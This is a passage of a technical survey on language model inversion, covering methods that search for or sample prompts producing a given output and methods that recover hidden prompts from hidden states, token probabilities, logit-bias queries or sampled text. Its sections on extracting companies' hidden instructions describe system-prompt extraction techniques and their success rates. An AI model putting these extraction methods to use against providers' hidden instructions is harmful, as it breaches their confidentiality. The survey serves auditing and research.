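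The combined model has a lower average score than DPO alone but a higher best score. The best score matters more because an auditor can score every candidate and discard the failures. It is higher because different targets suit different strategies, but part of the gain may come from extra attempts. The combined model's average score and entropy exactly equal the unweighted means of the four rounds, which suggests that Li and colleagues pooled the prompts from all of them. If the pool held 25 prompts from each round, the combined model had 100 attempts per target, while the others had 25.

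Li and colleagues also compared scores with how much each prompt repeats the target. The four rounds together covered the whole range of repetition and scored higher throughout than supervised training or DPO alone. This is the most relevant result for an auditor because it means the higher scores don't come only from copying.

The results don't include the gold prompts' scores, so it is unclear whether the investigators' prompts did as well as the gold prompts. The results also omit the share of targets that greedy decoding reproduced exactly. With a typical probability of 59% per token, greedy decoding could still reproduce a 64-token target exactly, but sampling would practically never do so, because the probability of the whole text is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

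Li and colleagues ran nine rounds and found limited gains after about the fourth. Likelihood and fluency fell in round 2 and then recovered, while entropy rose and then declined. The team also tried a standard weighting that gives later rounds more influence, so that after four rounds the first would count for 10% and the last for 40%. Equal weights gave more variety and a better value of the full objective, but slightly lower likelihood and fluency. In the second test, repeating DPO many times within a round eventually made the likelihood drop sharply and the investigator write gibberish. Li and colleagues attribute this to training on prompts with too little variety.

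### Gains and costs compared with a reverse-order model

The investigator's main advantage is that it learns about one particular target model. If that model has a quirk, such as making a false claim about a senator, the supervised pairs can contain it, and the likelihood-based reward will favor prompts that bring it out. Li and colleagues contrast this with the reverse model of Pfau and colleagues, which learned from general text. The reverse model of Suhail and colleagues learns from the target model's own text, but it has no later training stage that rewards prompts with a high likelihood.

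Preference training can also make a prompt common that the supervised investigator writes only once in a thousand attempts, if that prompt wins its comparisons. But the investigator has to sample the prompt first, and with five prompts per target, it will miss many good ones.

Li and colleagues did not run a reverse-order model on their 4,096 targets, so nobody can tell from this test which approach finds better prompts.

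The main drawback is that the auditor has to repeat most of the work for each new target model: generating new outputs, training on them, and scoring new prompts in every round. With 25,000 target outputs, five prompts each and four rounds, the scoring alone takes about 500,000 forward passes of the target model. The gradient searches in the comparison by Skapars and colleagues used nearly as many passes to find a single prompt. Once the investigator is trained, each further target output needs only 25 prompts, with one forward pass to score each. All of Li and colleagues' experiments ran on a single machine with eight GPUs, and in the second test an investigator with one billion parameters did as well as one with eight billion.

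The training targets also have to resemble the ones the auditor cares about. Li and colleagues describe the choice of these targets as the main design decision in the DPO stage. An auditor interested in false statements about politicians would need thousands of them, which a language model could write because this stage requires no matching prompts. The auditor could even include the exact sentences under investigation. It is unclear whether Li and colleagues included their test targets in training. They say the DPO rounds did not use the gold prompts, but they don't rule out that the 4,096 test outputs were among the 25,000 used for training. If they were, the table shows how well an investigator does on targets it was trained on, and its scores on new ones could be lower.

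## Inversion as Bayesian inference over prompts

Li and colleagues give fluency a weight of 0.1 in their web-text test, but another auditor might reasonably choose a higher or lower weight. Bayes' rule removes this choice because it ranks prompts by the likelihood multiplied by the prior, with equal weight on each.

### Why likelihood alone gives gibberish

Suppose a search has found two prompts for the same target output y.

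| Prompt | Prior, p(x) | Likelihood, p(y\|x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 10⁻¹³ |
| A string of symbols | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

A search that maximises the likelihood picks the string of symbols, because it makes the output nine times as likely as the question does. But by Bayes' rule, given the output, the question is about 10²⁷ times as probable as the string. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so no prompt can have more than ten times the question's likelihood, while the question's prior is 10²⁸ times the string's.

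This matters because a rough count suggests that effective gibberish is plentiful. There are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If ordinary prompts have a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones, so there are about 50¹⁰, or 10¹⁷, readable prompts. Unreadable strings therefore outnumber readable ones by about 10³⁰ to one. Suppose that one readable prompt in a million produces the target, but only one unreadable string in 10³⁰ does. Then there are 10¹⁷ unreadable solutions and 10¹¹ readable ones. These success rates are invented, but they illustrate why a search that ignores readability would be very unlikely to end on a readable prompt.

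The large number of unreadable strings doesn't outweigh their low prior probabilities, because the priors of all ten-token strings add up to 1. If a language model writes gibberish once in a thousand texts, the unreadable strings have a total prior of 0.001. At the success rates above, the readable solutions would have a total prior of about 10⁻⁶ and the unreadable ones about 10⁻³³.

The missing prior explains which prompts score best, but the search method also affects which prompts are found. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the prior to GCG's objective, searches from random tokens still returned gibberish. The posterior also doesn't always favour readable text. If the question in the table had a likelihood of 10⁻³⁰, the product of its prior and likelihood would be 10⁻⁴², and the string of symbols would have a higher posterior probability. Posterior probabilities are relative, so the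 most probable prompts can be unreadable when no readable prompt makes the output likely.

### The most probable prompt and a typical one

An optimiser that maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x) searches for the single most probable prompt given the output. This strongly favours short prompts, because at a perplexity of 50 each extra token divides the prior by about 50. A common word with a prior of 10⁻³ and a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ scores 10⁻⁹. A ten-token question with a prior of 10⁻¹⁷ scores lower even if it always produces the target. Unless the auditor fixes the length, the most probable prompt may therefore be one that almost never produces the target.

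A sampler instead draws prompts in proportion to their posterior probability. Each long prompt is improbable, but there are so many of them that a sample will usually contain some. For the target "Paris", the prompt "The capital of France is" might have 2% of the posterior, more than any other prompt, while thousands of sentences about travel together have 60%. The optimiser would return the geography prompt, but about sixty of a hundred sampled prompts would concern travel.

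An auditor who only wants to know whether the model can produce y needs just one effective prompt, and that prompt's likelihood matters more than its posterior probability. A sample from the posterior helps describe the circumstances in which y usually appears. With an estimate of p(y), the auditor can also use the sample to estimate frequencies. If one prompt in a million from the prior leads to "Paris", and 60% of the sampled prompts are about travel, then about 0.6 prompts per million are travel prompts that lead to "Paris".

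Sampling matters most for short targets. Yin and colleagues use an identity for entropy H, the average uncertainty of a quantity:

H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

When outputs are longer and more varied than prompts, the right side is positive, so knowing the output leaves less uncertainty about the prompt than knowing the prompt leaves about the output. A long paragraph may narrow the posterior to a few closely related prompts, but an output that is just a name leaves it very broad.

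### Whose prior to use

All these figures depend on which model or collection of text supplies the prior p(x). The simplest choice is the target model itself, which Nando Tezoh et al. and Li et al. both use in their objectives. The likelihood and the prior then come from the same distribution, that of text the target model writes on its own, and the posterior describes what the model would have written before y. This suits a model trained on web pages. But people write a chat model's prompts, and the model may assign odd probabilities to user messages because its later training concentrates on the answers.

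Using a separate model for the prior avoids the target model's peculiarities, and an auditor can steer that model with instructions. *GFlowPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers a reference model this way when searching for instructions that help a model with a task. The reference model's prompt describes a friend who received an instruction and five inputs and wrote an output for each, and it ends with "The instruction is:". The probability the reference model gives each possible instruction serves as the prior. An auditor could similarly prompt a model for questions that a bank's customers might send to a chatbot.

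A record of real prompts is the most relevant source for predicting what users will encounter. A log alone would give a prior of zero to every prompt it doesn't contain, so researchers train a model on it. Li and colleagues trained some of their inverse models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, because its prompts are varied and natural. But people had written some of those prompts specifically to manipulate chatbots, so the researchers also tried UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. Records of real use may therefore include prompts that an auditor wouldn't consider ordinary use.

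The choice of prior can greatly change the answer. Suppose "over the lazy dog" has a likelihood of 0.89 given the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" and 0.95 given a request to repeat "over the lazy dog". If the fox prompt is a thousand times as common on the web as the request, a prior based on web text gives posterior odds of about 940 to 1 for the fox prompt. If the two are equally common in a chat log, a prior based on that log gives them almost equal posterior probability.

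### How BayesPrompt edits a question

BayesPrompt, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues published in August 2026, samples from the posterior by making small random edits to a prompt. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods in which each new sample depends only on the one before it. The procedure for a quiz answer y is as follows:

1. Draw a starting question from a reverse language model that has read the answer.
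2. Choose the type of edit: a replacement with probability 0.6, an insertion with probability 0.2 or a deletion with probability 0.2.
3. Choose a position at random. For a replacement or an insertion, draw the new token either from the forward model, given the words before that position, or from the reverse model, given the words after it and the answer. A replacement may change two tokens at once.
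4. Accept the edited question x′ with the probability below. Otherwise keep the current question x for another step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and return the final question.

The acceptance probability comes from the Metropolis-Hastings rule:

α = min(1, [p(x′) p(y|x′) Q(x|x′)] / [p(x) p(y|x) Q(x′|x)])

Q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current question is x. The unknown p(y) cancels, as in any comparison of two prompts.

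Suppose the answer is "Roger Federer" and the current question is "who has the most wimbledon titles". The forward model proposes replacing "wimbledon" with "tennis".

| Probability | "wimbledon" | "tennis" |
|---|---|---|
| Of the word after "who has the most" | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Of "titles" coming next | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Of the answer after the whole question | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Product | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

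The opening words are the same in both questions, so their probabilities cancel. The new question is 0.53 times as probable as the old one. But the forward model proposes "tennis" four times as often as it would propose "wimbledon" in the reverse edit, so the rule divides 0.53 by four, and the program accepts the edit with a probability of about 0.13. The ratio for the reverse edit is 7.5, so the program would always accept it.

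This correction preserves the posterior proportions. With many chains running at once in those proportions, there are 30 at the "wimbledon" question for every 16 at the "tennis" question. The rate of moves from "wimbledon" to "tennis" is then proportional to 30 × 0.002 × 0.133, and the rate of moves back is proportional to 16 × 0.0005 × 1. Both products are about 0.008, so the ratio stays at 30 to 16.

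The new word's own probability appears in both the prior and the proposal, so it cancels. The remaining factors measure how well the later words and the answer fit, and their ratio is (0.10 × 0.08) / (0.30 × 0.20), which is again 0.13. The sampler in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* extends this cancellation by cutting a text at a random point and having the model rewrite everything after the cut. This removes all the model's probabilities from the ratio, leaving only the change in the property under study and the lengths of the two texts. For inversion, the ratio would depend on p(y|x′)/p(y|x) and the lengths, but the rewrite would often discard a good ending along with a bad word.

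### Results on 371 quiz answers

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested BayesPrompt on the 371 quiz pairs they had used for GCG and PEZ, using their fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B as the forward and reverse models.

The answers were modestly less likely after BayesPrompt's questions than after the real ones, and their likelihoods varied less from case to case. The closest competitor was GCG with the prior in its objective, started from a question generated by the reverse model. Its gap from the real questions was similar in size to BayesPrompt's, although BayesPrompt came slightly closer in both likelihood and fluency. Much of BayesPrompt's advantage over GCG with a random start may therefore come from the reverse model. The published likelihood comparisons omit the reverse model's unedited questions, so they don't show how much the sampling added.

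The examples are mixed. For "Roger Federer", BayesPrompt found "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", and the model seems to have answered correctly. For one of two questions about Sebastian Vettel, it ended on "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", which apparently led to "Lewis Hamilton". A question about the two sides in the First World War became "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the listed answer is "France". A sampler can validly return a low-likelihood prompt if the prompt's prior is high, but an auditor would still have to discard the Vettel and war prompts.

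### What a 2% acceptance rate shows

Late in the runs, BayesPrompt accepted about 2% of its proposed edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute the low rate to good starting questions, which already had high posterior probability, so few edits improved on them. But poor proposals would also produce a low rate. The forward model picks a replacement word without using the words after it, and the reverse model picks one without using the words before it, so most replacements probably fit the sentence on only one side.

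A chain has converged when it samples prompts in proportion to their posterior probability, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether this has happened. A chain that accepts 2% of edits makes about 20 changes in 1,000 steps and 20,000 in a million, which may be enough to converge. A chain that accepts 90% could spend its whole run alternating between two synonyms.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues also compared chains using forward proposals with chains using reverse proposals. Averaged over the 371 answers, log p(x, y) settled at about the same value for both, and they conclude that the sampler is "well-mixed". This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because both sets of chains started from reverse-model questions and could agree simply because neither had moved far. Two very different collections of questions can also have the same average log p(x, y).

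One example suggests that BayesPrompt stays close to its starting question. PEZ, starting from a reverse-model question for "Sebastian Vettel", returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the world?" BayesPrompt returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". If both began with the same question, BayesPrompt may have changed only the last few words. Single-token edits make larger changes slow because the chain has to pass through awkward intermediate questions. If an intermediate question is a million times less probable than the current one, the program may have to propose the same change about a million times before accepting it.

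A stricter test would start chains from very different questions and compare the questions they visit, not just their average score. The sampler's output can also be compared with exact posterior samples, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use in both training and evaluation in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. To get one, the model writes a prompt x and then samples an output y. This pair has probability p(x) p(y|x), which equals p(y) p(x|y). Drawing x first is therefore equivalent to drawing y first and then x from the posterior given y, so x is an exact posterior sample for that y. The human-written quiz questions aren't exact posterior samples, because the model didn't write them. The method works only for outputs that the model happens to produce, so it can test a sampler but can't find prompts for a rare target.

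### The investigator objective as variational inference

MCMC has to run a new chain for every target. Variational inference avoids this by training a model that is easy to sample from until its distribution comes as close as possible to the posterior. Li and colleagues note that their objective does exactly this when both of its weights are 1. For one target, the objective is then the average, over prompts x that the investigator writes, of

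log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log q(x|y)

By Bayes' rule, the first two terms add up to log p(x|y) + log p(y). The value of log p(y) is the same for every prompt, so the average becomes

log p(y) − KL(q ‖ p)

Here KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior, the average of log q(x|y) − log p(x|y) over the investigator's prompts. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training can't change log p(y), so maximising the objective means minimising the divergence. The objective is also a lower bound on log p(y), so an auditor can use it to show that the output has at least a certain probability under the chosen prior.

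This divergence penalises an investigator heavily for writing improbable prompts but only lightly for leaving out probable ones. If the posterior gives two prompts 60% and 40%, an investigator that always writes the first has a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Even an investigator that covers only 1% of a posterior, with its prompts in the right proportions, has a divergence of just log(1/0.01), or 4.6. Averaging over posterior samples instead gives the opposite divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is infinite if the investigator gives zero probability to any prompt that the posterior includes. Supervised training on prompts and outputs sampled from the model minimises this second divergence, so it encourages the investigator to cover the posterior widely.

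On web text, Li and colleagues used weights of 0.6 for entropy and 0.1 for fluency. With these weights, the ideal investigator generates each prompt with a probability proportional to p(y|x)^(1/0.6) × p(x)^(0.1/0.6). In the example at the start of this section, this reduces the readable question's advantage over the string of symbols from a factor of 10²⁷ to about 1,200. Unreadable solutions may outnumber readable ones by far more than 1,200 to 1, so the objective alone might not keep the prompts fluent. Li and colleagues observe that starting from a pretrained language model also pushes the investigator towards fluent text, and this may have a larger effect than the fluency term.

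### Reweighting a reverse model's samples

Importance weighting corrects samples from an imperfect model without training it further. A reverse language model suits this purpose because it gives the exact probability r(x|y) of every prompt it generates. The models of Pfau and colleagues, Yin and colleagues and Suhail and colleagues all have this property. Each sampled prompt gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) p(y|x) / r(x|y)

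A program then draws from the samples in proportion to their weights. Suppose the posterior ratio of "I have always wanted to visit" to "The capital of France is", given the output "Paris", is 300 to 90, but the reverse model generates them in a ratio of 90 to 10. Each copy of the travel prompt gets a weight of 300/90, or about 3.3, and each copy of the geography prompt gets 90/10, or 9. In a hundred samples, the total weights come to 300 and 90, matching the posterior ratio. The average weight is also an unbiased estimate of p(y).

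The method fails when a few weights dominate. A standard check is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one prompt out of a hundred has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have weights of 1, the effective size is about 1.2, so the sample is little better than a single prompt. The check can also miss a bad sample. If the reverse model rarely generates the best prompts, the sample may contain none of them, and the weights of the prompts it does contain can still be even.

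*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses the same method to control the grammatical structure of generated sentences. Yin and colleagues used their reverse model's probabilities to rank answers, not to weight prompts. The closest test of the idea on inputs is in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which measures how often random inputs lead to a particular next token. The paper establishes the true probabilities by running three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs each. The estimators then had 65,536 runs per target, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

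One estimator used gradients to sample tokens that favored the target output more often, treating each position independently. The other used a Metropolis-Hastings walk through the inputs, with proposals adapted from GCG. Both did better than plain sampling. The independent method did better on the smaller models and the walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. However, the experiments drew each input token separately, so even the "English" inputs were strings of unrelated words rather than real prompts.

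### Discarding weak prompts early

Importance weighting evaluates a prompt only when it is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo saves computation by building many prompts in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, it weights the partial prompts, copies those with high weights, and drops those with low ones.

The difficulty is to judge a partial prompt before the target output comes into view. Zhao and colleagues train a network, called a twist function, to estimate the probability ψ that the target will follow once the model has completed the prompt from this beginning. After token t, the weight is

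wₜ = [p(xₜ|x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ|x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)] × ψₜ / ψₜ₋₁

where q is the model that proposed the token. If the target model itself proposes the tokens, the first ratio is 1. Suppose four prompts for "over the lazy dog" begin with "The quick", "The cat", "The old" and "The next", and the estimates are 0.03 for the first and 0.0001 for each of the others. Each of the four places then goes to "The quick" with a probability of 99%, and the copies can continue in different ways. The last step uses the real likelihood instead of an estimate, so errors in the twist function don't bias the estimate of p(y). They do waste samples, and a good beginning that the program drops too early can't come back.

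Zhao and colleagues tested this on a task close to inversion, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Every story began "Once upon a time, there was a", and the methods had to infer the next 15 tokens from the ten that followed them. They measured KL(p ‖ q) for single draws across 2,000 cases. The best twist function scored 7.4, while PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, scored 14.1. A model trained directly on exact posterior samples did best, at 4.9, which means it typically gives a true sample about 1/130 of the correct probability, compared with less than a millionth for PPO.

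This result favours plain supervised training on text sampled from the target model, at least when such text is available. The comparison didn't include the full parallel procedure, which could narrow the gap by using many partial prompts at once. Rare targets may have no exact samples to learn from, and in a separate test on a rare kind of story, twist functions greatly reduced the number of samples needed.

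### Training in proportion to the posterior

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, offer another way to train an inverse model. The aim is to write each prompt with a probability proportional to a reward, here R(x) = p(x) p(y|x). One version of the objective minimises

(log Z + log q(x|y) − log R(x))²

where Z is an estimate of the total reward of all prompts. If the expression is zero for every prompt, then q(x|y) = R(x)/Z, which is the posterior, and Z equals p(y). Suppose only two prompts matter, with rewards of 6 × 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹³, and the model writes them 90% and 10% of the time. The ratios of reward to probability are 6.7 × 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹². Training makes the first prompt rarer and the second more common until both ratios equal 10⁻¹², which happens at 60% and 40%.

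The model can be trained on prompts from its own earlier attempts or from another search, so the results of each compute-intensive run of the target model can be reused many times. Methods that learn only from attempts by the current version of the model have to keep generating new ones.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied GFlowNets to language models, partly because good MCMC proposals are hard to design when the probable texts differ greatly from one another. They list reverse generation from a known ending as a special case, but their experiments covered other tasks. The closest was writing the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story given the other four. On a measure of similarity to the real sentence, the GFlowNet scored 0.184, against 0.094 for supervised training on the same 900 stories. The ranking was the opposite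 in the children's story test, perhaps because 900 stories are too few for supervised training, while Zhao and colleagues could generate as many examples as they needed. The other tests covered sentence continuation, film review classification and arithmetic, with models of up to six billion parameters.

Cho and colleagues treated prompt learning as a sampling problem, using a GFlowNet, six months before Nando Tezoh and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that did so. Cho and colleagues' posterior is over instructions for a task, given a few worked examples. On six text classification datasets, the instructions they found averaged 78.7% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method and 65.2% for human-written instructions. Their instructions also did well on question answering and reasoning.

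Two of their changes would matter to an auditor. They replaced the likelihood with the number of correct answers because the likelihood on the training examples predicted test accuracy poorly. They also kept adding successful instructions to the text the reference model reads, which shifts the prior during the search. This helps find a good instruction, but the results are no longer samples from the posterior under the original prior, so an auditor couldn't use them to estimate how often ordinary prompts lead to an output.

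## Recovering the prompt that was actually used

Sampling from the posterior shows which prompts plausibly lead to an output, but sometimes we want to know what a particular person typed or what hidden instructions a company wrote. Likelihood and fluency are then only clues, because the real prompt may have been clumsy or unlikely to produce the output. The chances of success depend mostly on whether the original run's hidden states, next-token probabilities or only its text survive.

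### Exact recovery from hidden states

At every position in a prompt, each layer of the target model computes a hidden state, which depends on the token there and on all the tokens before it. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely end in different states has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final hidden states. With the prompts fixed, this distance depends only on the model's weights. The model combines sums, products, exponentials and other smooth operations, so the distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
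2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, in the way that a curve in a plane has no area.
3. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, for example, one can switch off everything except the embeddings.
4. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because its steps can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

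Someone could still build an exception by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states, so a computer's rounding could make two close states identical. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances for 100,000 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest final states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting them as identical was 0.000001. Rounding the weights to four bits, which the proof doesn't cover, produced no identical states either.

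Knowing that only one prompt fits is not the same as finding it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, finds the prompt when the hidden states at every position of one layer are available. It relies on the fact that a state can't depend on later tokens:

1. Run the model on one candidate token after another until one of them gives the first observed state.
2. Keep that token and try candidates for the second position after it.
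3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

If the prompt is "The quick brown fox jumps", only "The" produces the first state, and after "The", only "quick" produces the second. Recovering a 20-token GPT-2 prompt therefore takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, although there are about 10⁹⁴ such prompts. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, so it usually needs far fewer trials.

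In a test on the smallest GPT-2, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error. Ten of them were strings of random tokens, so the method doesn't depend on ordinary language. SipIt averaged 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour, while PEZ took longer still and recovered nothing. On four-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SipIt recovered every ten-token prompt after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

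*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different gradient method on GPT-2's last layer. The method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly, and 97.5% with a wider window of candidate tokens. The paper concludes that most errors were near misses, not real ambiguities.

Few people see a model's hidden states, though the operator of one machine might when the model's layers are split across several. SipIt also needs the states at every position. In theory, the state at the last position alone identifies the prompt, but using it to check a guess at the first token requires guessing all the other tokens too. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

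### Reading the next-token probabilities

The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state, so they too contain information about the whole prompt. Morris and colleagues tested this by replacing one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. The next-token probabilities differed slightly even far from the replaced word, and much of the difference was among unlikely tokens.

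Morris and colleagues base their inverse model on T5, a Google model that takes one text as input and generates another. Since the input here is Llama 2's 32,000 log-probabilities rather than text, they split the list into 42 pieces and feed these to T5 in place of word embeddings. They then train T5 on about two million examples to generate the prompt.

The inverse model exactly recovered 27% of new prompts from the same collection for the 7B base version of Llama 2, with a BLEU score of 59 out of 100. For the chat version, it recovered 23% exactly and scored 58. A T5 model trained on single text outputs from the chat version scored 26 and recovered no prompt exactly. Even with probabilities, the inverse model could get names wrong. It reconstructed a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship as one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program".

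Companies seldom return all the probabilities, but some let customers add a bias to a chosen token's score. The smallest bias that makes the token the model's first choice equals the gap in log-probability between that token and the usual first choice. A customer can find this bias by binary search and repeat the search for every other token. At ten queries per token, covering Llama 2's vocabulary would take 320,000 queries.

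Nazir and colleagues reduce this cost with a method called PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences). Let h be the last hidden state, a list of D numbers. The model gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Z

where wᵢ is a fixed list of D numbers for that token and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by the probability of a reference token r removes Z:

log(pᵢ / pᵣ) = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

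Each token therefore gives one linear equation in h. D independent equations are enough to solve for h, which gives all the other probabilities. In Llama 2 7B, D is 4,096, so about an eighth of the 32,000 probabilities determine the rest. PILS passes the log ratios to its inverse model without solving the equations. It uses about a hundred more tokens than the minimum because some equations nearly duplicate others.

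The saving makes it practical to read the probabilities at many generation steps. This helps because the last of three requests in a prompt, for example, may barely affect the first token of the answer but strongly affect later ones. The table shows the share of prompts recovered exactly from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Both inverse models had trained on prompts like those in the "General" column. The "Conversation" column uses prompts that Anthropic collected to train assistants.

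| Inverse model | Steps in training | Steps in the test | General | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| PILS | 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS | 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS | 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

On code, the same inverse model recovered 56.7% of prompts instead of 23.4% when it read more of each answer. Perhaps Llama 2 tends to restate coding instructions some way into its reply. The conversation results are a better guide to unfamiliar prompts, and even the best version failed to recover 87% of them. Llama 3 was harder to invert. With 16 steps in training and 32 in the test, PILS recovered 32.6% of general prompts, 21.6% of code prompts and 5.1% of conversation prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 3 was trained more thoroughly after pretraining.

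Even a few of the model's scores make the prompt much easier to recover. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars and colleagues used 100 output tokens and raised the recovery rate from 16.7% to 69.0% by adding only the model's score for its top token at each step.

### Working from text alone

Several outputs from the same prompt reveal more about it than one does, because different outputs reflect different parts of the prompt. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the example of asking Llama 2 which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is nonrenewable. One answer starts with "Of the options given", which suggests that the prompt contained a list. Another omits this phrase but explains how coal forms.

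Zhang and colleagues' inverse model, output2prompt, is another T5 model and reads 64 outputs for each prompt. It encodes each output separately and combines the results only when it writes the prompt. Comparing each token with the tokens in all 64 outputs, rather than only those in its own, would take about 64 times as much memory. They trained the model on 30,000 prompts, far fewer than the two million Morris and colleagues used.

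Output2prompt recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama 2 and 41.0% from the base version. Morris and colleagues recovered none from text alone, but given these results, that seems to reflect their use of a single output more than a limit of text itself. More varied outputs helped. BLEU for the chat version rose from 45 at the ordinary sampling setting to 57 when Zhang and colleagues made the sampling more random. Going from 64 to 256 outputs added less than one point.

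The method did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. On ShareGPT conversations, BLEU fell to 2.5 and there were almost no exact matches. Outputs also can't reveal an instruction that never affected them, no matter how many are collected. Zhang and colleagues describe a hidden prompt that makes a model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", after which it acts as a futurist. Someone who never types that word would recover only the part about the historian.

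Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, use five outputs and no training:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the five outputs and proposes five prompts.
2. A program runs each proposed prompt and measures how many words the result shares with each original output. The prompt's score is halfway between its average overlap and its highest.
3. GPT-3.5 describes how the new outputs differ from the originals and revises the prompts accordingly.
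4. The program keeps the best five prompts and repeats the process. After five rounds, it returns the one with the highest score.

Using several outputs helps separate the prompt from details the model added. Given one answer about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 reconstructed a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, none of which were in the original. Given five answers, it left out customer service and data analytics and recovered more of the real request, including the number of ideas. The full method beat output2prompt in cosine similarity to the original prompts by an average of 6.2% on outputs from Llama 2 and 10.9% on outputs from GPT-3.5.

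Inv2A, the method in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, needs one output to recover a user's prompt and uses eight for a company's hidden instructions. A small encoder turns the output into a series of vectors, which the target model processes as if they were word embeddings to generate the reconstructed prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different outputs from the same prompt. It then learns from pairs of outputs and prompts, while the target model's weights stay fixed.

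Across eight collections of user prompts, Inv2A scored 41.8 on BLEU and recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly. Output2prompt scored 35.3 and recovered 4.0% exactly, and it needed several times as much training data to match Inv2A. On hidden instructions, Inv2A scored 24.3 on BLEU and recovered 0.4% exactly, or two prompts out of 500.

### Resembling the prompt or reproducing the output

The same reconstructions score much higher on looser metrics. Inv2A recovered 0.4% of the hidden instructions exactly, but its reconstructions scored 92.8% on cosine similarity and 94.2% with GPT-4o as judge.

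Cosine similarity can make a method look better than it is because unrelated texts don't score zero. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues found that random starting prompts, which shared practically no tokens with the originals, scored about 70%. With the same embedding model, output2prompt scored 84% on the ShareGPT conversations, which is only about halfway from random text to a perfect match. The score also depends on the embedding model. On the same test set, Li and Klabjan's method scored 90.1% with one OpenAI model and 71.2% with a newer one. Nazir and colleagues omit the measure because its values are nearly always high.

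BLEU, token F1, exact match and cosine similarity all compare the recovered prompt with the original. Checking whether the recovered prompt reproduces the output requires running it. One prompt in Morris and colleagues' test asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The reconstruction asked whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won a Pulitzer Prize in the year it came out. The structure is nearly the same, but a correct answer would concern a different author, book and prize.

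Zhang and colleagues tried to measure whether a reconstructed prompt functions like the original by asking GPT-4o whether the two would be likely to produce similar outputs. GPT-4o answered yes for 82.9% of the reconstructions in their main test. But it only read the prompts, so it was still judging resemblance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is noisy. After they fine-tuned output2prompt on a few ShareGPT prompts, BLEU on that collection rose from 2.5 to 7.5, while the share of yes answers fell from 43.8% to 39.5%. Li and Klabjan run their candidate prompts, but only to choose among them, and their main results measure similarity to the original prompt.

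### Tracing a quotation

A short output can't identify its prompt the way hidden states can, because decoding discards too much information. Under greedy decoding, a one-token output from GPT-2 has only 50,257 possible values, but there are 50,257¹⁰ ten-token prompts, so on average about 2 × 10⁴² prompts share each output. A hidden state in the smallest GPT-2 consists of 768 numbers, which is more than enough to represent each of those prompts differently.

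A longer output narrows down which prompts could have produced it, but the right one may still be hard to find. With 50 tokens of output, the search by Skapars and colleagues made no false matches, but it found only about one in six very short prompts.

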